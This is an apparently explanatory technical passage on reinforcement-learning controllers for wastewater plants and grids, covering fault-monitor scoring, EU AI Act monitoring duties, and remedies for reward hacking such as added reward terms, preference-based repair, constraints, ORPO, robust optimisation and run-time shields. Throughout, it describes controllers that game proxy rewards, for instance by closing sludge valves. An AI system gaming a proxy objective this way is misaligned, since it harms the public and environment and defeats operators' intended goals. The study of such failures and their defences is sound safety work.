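If a plant has a faulty sensor for 5% of the year, a monitor that never raises an alarm scores 95% on an index that counts missed faults and false alarms equally. The index also scores the two kinds of error separately, and this monitor gets 0% for avoiding missed faults and 100% for avoiding false alarms.

Users should therefore report the separate scores as well. The Task Group says the penalty settings need further tuning and should reflect the real costs of each error. It also suggests that a monitor's effect on the plant's performance may matter more in practice than the monitor's score alone.

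BSM1_LT was designed for broken equipment and disturbed processes, not for a working controller with the wrong objective. Researchers could extend it by replacing the normal controller with one that stops removing sludge and treating the switch as the start of a fault. They would also have to increase τ, the urgency setting, from the 45 minutes in the Task Group's illustration to several days to suit a build-up of sludge. Harms outside the model, such as nitrous oxide emissions, would need additional equations.

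### Monitoring duties under the EU AI Act

Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, known as the AI Act, sets monitoring duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. For such systems:

- the system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime;
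- the provider must collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use;
- the operator must monitor it according to the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- an operator with reason to believe that the system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities;
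- the provider must report serious incidents, generally within 15 days, or within two days if they seriously and irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure.

The Act counts serious harm to the environment as a serious incident. It does not list the physical quantities that a water utility should record, so a log of the controller's score and actions might contain little information about a harm that the cost function omits.

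These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Whether a process optimiser is a safety component depends on what it does. The Act's definition, as adopted in 2024, covers a component that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. The preamble describes safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. One of its examples is a system that monitors water pressure.

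A controller that only reduces a pumping station's electricity bill would probably fall outside this description. Software that doses chemicals in drinking water is harder to classify. It has no dedicated safety function and the plant needs dosing to operate, which suggests that it falls outside the preamble's description. But a wrong dose could endanger health, which brings it within the wording of the definition. Independent interlocks that stop a dangerous dose would strengthen the argument that the software is not a safety component.

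Sewage treatment may not be covered, because the list refers to the supply of water and does not mention wastewater. In a drinking-water plant, an AI system that detects dangerous faults is more likely to count as high-risk than the optimiser it monitors.

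## Changing the objective or limiting the controller

When tests or monitoring reveal a harmful policy, engineers can change what the controller optimises or restrict what it may do. The table compares four remedies.

| Remedy | What the designer needs to know | What it costs | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the missing term to the reward | Which harm is missing, how to measure it and what price to give it | A sensor or model, and retraining | The new reward is still a proxy |
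| Replace penalties with constraints | Which harm matters, how to measure it and how much is acceptable | Harder training | The controller can use all the room a limit leaves |
| Keep the policy near a reference policy | A trusted policy, and how well the proxy works under it | Savings that depend on new ways of running the plant | The guarantee does not cover states the reference policy never visits |
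| Limit actions at run time | Which actions or states are dangerous, and often a fast model | Useful actions that the limit blocks | Damage can build up through steps that each look safe |

### Adding the missing term

The most direct remedy is to give the omitted harm a price. For nitrous oxide, the designer could minimise

$$\mathrm{OCI} + \lambda\,\mathrm{EQI} + w\,G$$

where *G* is the plant's nitrous oxide emissions in kilograms a day and *w* is the price of a kilogram.

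Example:

Suppose carbon dioxide costs 80 euros a tonne and electricity 0.10 euros per kilowatt-hour. A kilogram of nitrous oxide counts as 298 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so it costs 23.84 euros. One cost unit is the price of a kilowatt-hour, so *w* is about 238. In the simulations by Corominas and colleagues, lowering the oxygen set point from 2 to 1 saved 936 cost units a day. With this *w*, an extra 4 kilograms of nitrous oxide a day would cancel that saving, even without counting the dirtier effluent.

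Engineers can also target nitrous oxide with conventional controllers. Santín, Barbu and colleagues (2017), in *Control strategies for nitrous oxide emissions reduction on wastewater treatment plants operation*, designed a cascade, in which one controller adjusts another's set point. The cascade changes the oxygen set points in the aerated tanks to avoid the nitrous oxide peaks that occur when incomplete nitrification lets nitrite accumulate. They combined it with a cascade for ammonium so that the controllers would also respond to effluent quality and cost.

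In a version of BSM2 that includes greenhouse gases, the strategies cut nitrous oxide emissions by up to 29.86% compared with the default control. Santín and colleagues call the resulting balance between water quality and cost satisfactory. A reduction that large would exceed the 10 to 25% uncertainty in nitrous oxide measurements, so measurements at a real plant could test it. Until then, the figure depends on the simulator's gas model. The strategies act on a mechanism in that model and may achieve less at a plant where other pathways produce much of the gas.

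#### A reward based on life-cycle impacts

A designer can also replace most of the reward. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal control towards sustainable wastewater treatment plants based on multi-agent reinforcement learning*, used life-cycle assessment, which counts the impacts of producing a plant's electricity and chemicals as well as those of running it. They simulated a plant in Jiangsu, China, that serves a population equivalent of about 10,000. One RL agent set the oxygen level and another set the dose of an aluminium salt that removes phosphorus. The agents minimised

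$$0.38\,E + 0.26\,P + 0.36\,G$$

Here *E* is energy use, *P* is eutrophication (the enrichment of water with nutrients) and *G* now covers all greenhouse gases. The researchers ran random actions, then scaled each term so that its lowest value in those runs was 0 and its highest was 1.

For comparison, they trained agents to minimise operating cost under the same effluent limits. The table shows the changes relative to fixed settings over ten simulated days.

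| Reward | Energy (kWh) | Cost (yuan) | Eutrophication (kg phosphate equivalent) | Greenhouse gases (kg CO₂ equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-cycle impacts | −922 | −974 | +2 | −722 |
| Operating cost | −1,376 | −1,328 | +4 | −1,012 |

The agents trained on cost saved more energy and avoided more greenhouse gas emissions than the agents whose reward included both. They did worse only on eutrophication, by 2 kilograms. Chen and colleagues call the overall performance of the two rewards comparable.

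At this plant, using less air was both cheaper and better for the climate. The cost-trained agents kept oxygen at an average of 0.9 grams per cubic metre, against 1.3 for the life-cycle agents. Less oxygen meant more nitrous oxide, but the study assumes that each kilowatt-hour of electricity emits 1.17 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so the emissions avoided by saving electricity outweighed the increase. If the cost-trained agents' additional energy saving was nearly all electricity, the life-cycle agents would have lower greenhouse gas emissions wherever electricity emits less than roughly 0.5 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, which is slightly above the European average cited earlier.

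The weights also affect the comparison. Electricity counts twice in the life-cycle reward, once as energy and again through its emissions. The eutrophication weight comes from a thesis that rated a different quantity, nutrient recovery from sludge. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the weights dramatically influence the results and that no best way to choose them is available.

Even this broader reward leaves out several harms. Its eutrophication term measures how much a discharge fertilises the water. Per unit of nitrogen, the published factors for ammonium and nitrate are both about 0.42, so the term does not account for ammonium's toxicity. Aluminium salts can suppress the bacteria that take up phosphorus and those that nitrify, but the simulation omits this effect. The agents trained on ten days of operation, less than the sludge's average age of 15 days.

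#### Learning the correction from people's choices

A designer may recognise bad operation without being able to write a formula for it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the original proxy and learn a correction *g* from people's choices:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

The correction depends on the state *s*, the action *a* and the next state *s*′. The method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, works in rounds:

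1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record runs of this policy and of a reference policy.
3. Ask people which run they prefer in each pair.
4. Adjust *g* to fit their answers, and repeat.

The method assumes that the probability of preferring one run to another is

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r(\tau_1)-\hat r(\tau_2))}}$$

where *r̂*(τ) is the total reward for run τ.

Example:

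A proxy scores a week with the sludge valve closed 3 points higher than a normal week. The formula predicts a 95% probability that operators will prefer the week with the closed valve, but they choose the normal week. Subtracting 6 points from the closed-valve week's score lowers the predicted probability to 5%.

Adding 6 points to the normal week's score would fit that answer equally well, but it could reward poor actions that the reference policy routinely takes. The training procedure therefore favours lowering the rejected run's score. It also discourages changing scores when the original proxy already ranked the pair correctly.

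Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on the traffic, COVID and insulin tasks and on a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. For the numbers of comparisons they tried, it matched or outperformed every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch. The final policies also did better than the reference policy in all four environments. They also proved that, in an idealised case with noiseless choices and comparisons of every recorded pair, once another round of repair no longer changes the policy, it is at least as good as the reference.

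These experiments used simulated judges instead of people. The researchers generated the judges' choices from the true reward, with some randomness, so the judges could detect every harm that the true reward contained. Operators comparing charts from two real weeks might notice rising sludge levels, but they could not object to nitrous oxide that nobody had measured. The runs can also be long, as an insulin run has 5,760 steps, which would take 60 days for a treatment plant controller that acts every 15 minutes.

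The benefits of repairing a reward may also be temporary. In the insulin task, training a policy for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the true result worse.

### Replacing penalties with constraints

A constraint states how much of a harm is acceptable, so the designer does not have to price it. In constrained RL, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J(\pi,R) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi,C_i)\le d_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

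*R* is the reward, *C*ᵢ measures a harm, such as time above the ammonium limit, and *d*ᵢ is the permitted total. The system in the Lleida pilot used a model of this kind. A common way to solve it is through the Lagrangian, which gives each constraint an adjustable price νᵢ:

$$\min_{\nu\ge 0}\ \max_\pi\ \Bigl[J(\pi,R)-\sum_i \nu_i\bigl(J(\pi,C_i)-d_i\bigr)\Bigr]$$

During training, the algorithm raises νᵢ while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers νᵢ, to a minimum of zero, while the policy stays within the limit.

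Example (invented figures):

Cutting aeration from normal to low saves the plant 300 cost units a day, but it raises the share of time that ammonium is above its limit from 5% to 20%.

A fixed penalty of 10 units for each percentage point adds 150 units to the cost of low aeration. This is less than the 300 units saved on electricity, so breaking the limit still lowers the total cost. A penalty of 25 units adds 375 and prevents this. If electricity prices double, however, the saving rises to 600 units, and breaking the limit lowers the total cost again.

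Now suppose the designer sets a constraint of 5%. The price starts at 10, and each round of training with low aeration raises it by 3. After four rounds the price is 22, and low aeration incurs a charge of 330 units to save 300, so training favours normal aeration. If electricity prices doubled, retraining would raise the price above 40 and the controller would meet the constraint again.

With a fixed penalty, a controller can still breach a limit if the saving is large enough. A constraint prevents this by raising the penalty until the breaches stop, but only if some policy can meet the limit. If a storm makes that impossible, the penalty rises indefinitely and can outweigh everything else in the objective.

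The constraint above limits an average over many runs, so nine weeks without a breach can offset a tenth in which ammonium exceeds its limit half the time. To prevent such weeks, a designer needs a separate limit on the worst case.

Chen and colleagues used a fixed penalty of 1 for breaching the effluent limits. The three weighted impacts normally add up to between 0 and 1, so in a single step, a breach would rarely reduce them by enough to outweigh the penalty. But the penalty is the same for a small breach as for a large one, so if heavy pollution makes a breach unavoidable, the penalty gives the agents no incentive to keep it small.

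Their experiments also show how closely agents follow the limits they are given. When the researchers relaxed the effluent standard, average oxygen fell from 1.3 to 0.8 grams per cubic metre. Nitrous oxide emissions were the highest of any case tested, and eutrophication rose from 2 to 8 kilograms above the level with fixed settings.

Tightening the phosphorus limit from 0.5 to 0.3 grams per cubic metre shifted harm from eutrophication to greenhouse gas emissions. The agents responded to the stricter limit by using four times as much aluminium salt. Over ten days, eutrophication was 10 kilograms of phosphate equivalent lower than with fixed settings, but greenhouse gas emissions were 3,730 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent higher, or 373 kilograms for each kilogram of phosphate equivalent avoided.

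Limiting greenhouse gases as well would address this trade-off, but only at a plant that can measure or model them. A plant without a gas sensor could set a minimum oxygen level instead. This minimum is a proxy for low emissions, and it does not help if the nitrous oxide comes from a shortage of carbon. Laidlaw and colleagues object more generally that constrained RL shifts the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing constraints and weights.

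### Staying near a reference policy

A designer who cannot list the missing harms can instead limit how far the controller departs from a way of running the plant that has worked. Laidlaw and colleagues developed occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO) for this purpose. It maximises

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})}, \qquad \lambda=\tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

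The first term is the proxy reward. The second penalises differences between the two policies' occupancy measures, μ. The chi-squared divergence is

$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}-1\right]$$

It grows quickly when the learned policy often visits states that are rare under the reference policy. Here λ is the penalty's weight, and σ̃ and *r* are the proxy's standard deviation and its correlation with the true reward, as defined earlier. In practice, a second neural network estimates the ratio by learning to distinguish the two policies' records.

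The method comes with a guarantee. Let Δ̃ be the improvement in the proxy over the reference policy and Δ the improvement in the true reward, each in standard deviations. Then

$$\Delta \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde\Delta-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Example:

If a policy improves the proxy by 1 standard deviation and its divergence from the reference policy is 2, a correlation of 0.9 between the proxy and the true reward guarantees that the true reward improves by at least 0.43 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.5, the lower bound is −0.45, so the policy could be worse than the reference.

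The experiments used the same tasks as before. The table gives the true reward, where values closer to zero are better. The last column shows how much of the gap ORPO closed between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | Reference policy | Penalty on differences in actions | ORPO | Trained on the true reward | Gap closed by ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 | 84% |
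| COVID | −12.26 | −12.29 | −10.68 | −2.65 | 16% |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 | 86% |

ORPO prevented the large losses that training on the proxy alone caused, but in the COVID task it gave up most of the possible improvement. The penalty discourages departures from past practice, and the best policy for that task probably departs from it substantially.

These results also depend on the true reward, which a designer would not know. The researchers tried several penalty weights and reported the one with the best true reward. If a utility could calculate the true reward, it could train the controller on it directly.

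#### Preparing for the worst reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same correlation but consider every true reward that fits it. Their policy maximises the result under the worst of these:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{R\in\mathcal R_r} J(\pi,R)$$

The set 𝓡ᵣ contains all rewards whose correlation with the proxy under the reference policy is *r*. If rewards are measured in standard deviations from their average under the reference policy, the problem becomes

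$$\max_\pi\ \left[r\,\tilde\Delta-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\tilde\Delta^2}\right]$$

Subtracting Δ̃² means the penalty applies only to the part of the departure that doesn't directly improve the proxy. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, this raises the guaranteed improvement from 0.43 to 0.46 standard deviations.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on the traffic, COVID and insulin tasks, the tomato grid world and a language model. Its worst-case results were better than ORPO's, and its true rewards remained competitive. For traffic and COVID, they also scored the finished policies under 1,000 randomly chosen rewards at each of several correlations. The max-min policies had the highest average reward and the lowest variation over a wide range of correlations.

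The max-min method's win on the worst-case score is partly expected, because it is the only method trained on that score. The evaluation also excluded the runs an operator would worry about most, those that entered states the reference policy never visits, and reported the time spent in such states separately.

A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known quantities, such as speed and acceleration. It can then identify the weights that would do the most damage, which may help a designer decide what to audit. Its advantage shrank when the true reward contained quantities that were missing from training. An omitted harm is such a quantity, so the version without this assumption is safer when the designer suspects that something is missing.

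#### States the reference policy never visits

Both guarantees cover only states and actions that also occur under the reference policy. For all others, the worst possible reward in Liu and colleagues' calculation has no lower limit.

In the invented oxygen plant, energy and footprint were perfectly correlated across the set points the operators used (*r* = 1). The formula therefore sets λ to zero, which removes the penalty and leaves nothing in the objective to keep the controller out of the range where nitrous oxide forms. A hard minimum at the lowest set point the operators used would make the guarantee apply again.

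Even a positive penalty may not keep a policy within known states, because the network only estimates the ratio. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO policies still visited states the reference policy did not, partly because the network was trained too little. More training reduced the time spent in those states. In the COVID and insulin tasks they detected no such visits, but caution that the network may have missed rare ones.

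When the reference policy has visited the harmful states, the penalty works, but at a price.

Example:

Suppose the operators of the oxygen plant had spent 10% of their time at 0.8 and the rest equally at 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. The policy with the best ORPO score spends 23% of its time at 0.8, the harmful set point, which is more than twice the operators' share. It spends another 52% at 1.5 and 25% at 2.5. Its average footprint is 257, compared with 275 for the operators and 500 for a controller that always stays at 0.8. Always staying at 1.5 would give 150.

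### Limiting actions at run time

The remedies so far change training. Engineers can also leave the policy as it is and place a check between it and the equipment. There are three common forms:

- an interlock applies a fixed rule, such as a minimum waste flow, whatever the policy requests;
- fallback control hands the plant to a simpler controller, such as the original PI loops, when a sensor fails or readings leave the range used in training;
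- a shield predicts the effect of each proposed action and blocks it if the prediction breaks a limit.

An interlock needs only a rule and a reliable way to enforce it, so engineers can test it without understanding the neural network. A shield can allow the controller more freedom because it evaluates each action in context, but it needs a model of the plant that runs faster than real time.

Malik tested a shield for power grids in 2026. It simulates each proposed action one step ahead and calculates the loading of every line, meaning its load as a share of its limit. If any line would exceed 98%, the shield blocks the action and the controller does nothing instead. (The main text describes a search for the closest safe action, but the appendix gives this simpler rule.)

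The table shows the results on a 14-substation grid with forced line outages, averaged over 20 runs of up to 200 steps.

| Agent | Steps survived | Average peak line loading | Blocked actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a shield | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| With a shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level agent with a shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield tripled survival time, but average peak loading remained above the limit the shield was meant to enforce. A shield can reject a bad action but may have no good one to replace it with. After an outage, doing nothing may leave a line overloaded, and the policy may not propose anything better.

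The two-level agent chooses from a predefined list of changes to the grid. It triggered the shield only about once in four runs, so its better result probably comes more from the agent and its list than from the shield. The outage test did not include an unshielded two-level agent, which would have settled the question.

On a larger grid, the test provides little evidence that the shield was necessary. The ordinary agent without a shield survived all 200 steps with an average peak loading of 88%, against 87% for a two-level agent with a safety filter. (Like the preprint's other figures, these need confirmation.)

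Malik recognises that one-step simulation may miss delayed overloads and proposes looking further ahead. At five minutes a step, even a full run of 200 steps lasts less than 17 hours. In a treatment plant, looking one step ahead would miss damage that develops much more slowly.

Example:

A controller proposes closing the sludge valve for the next 15 minutes. This would leave 26 kilograms of extra solids in a plant that holds 25 tonnes, an increase of 0.1%. A shield that checks only the next effluent reading approves the action, and approves it again every 15 minutes. After a week, the plant holds about 17 tonnes of extra solids.

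A limit of 27 tonnes on stored solids would stop the build-up within a day. An engineer has to know that stored solids matter to set this limit, and the plant needs a good enough estimate of them to enforce it.

Fallback control also has to take over while the plant can still recover. If a policy has wasted so much sludge that few nitrifying bacteria remain, switching back to the PI loops restores the old oxygen set point immediately, but ammonium stays high until the bacteria grow back.
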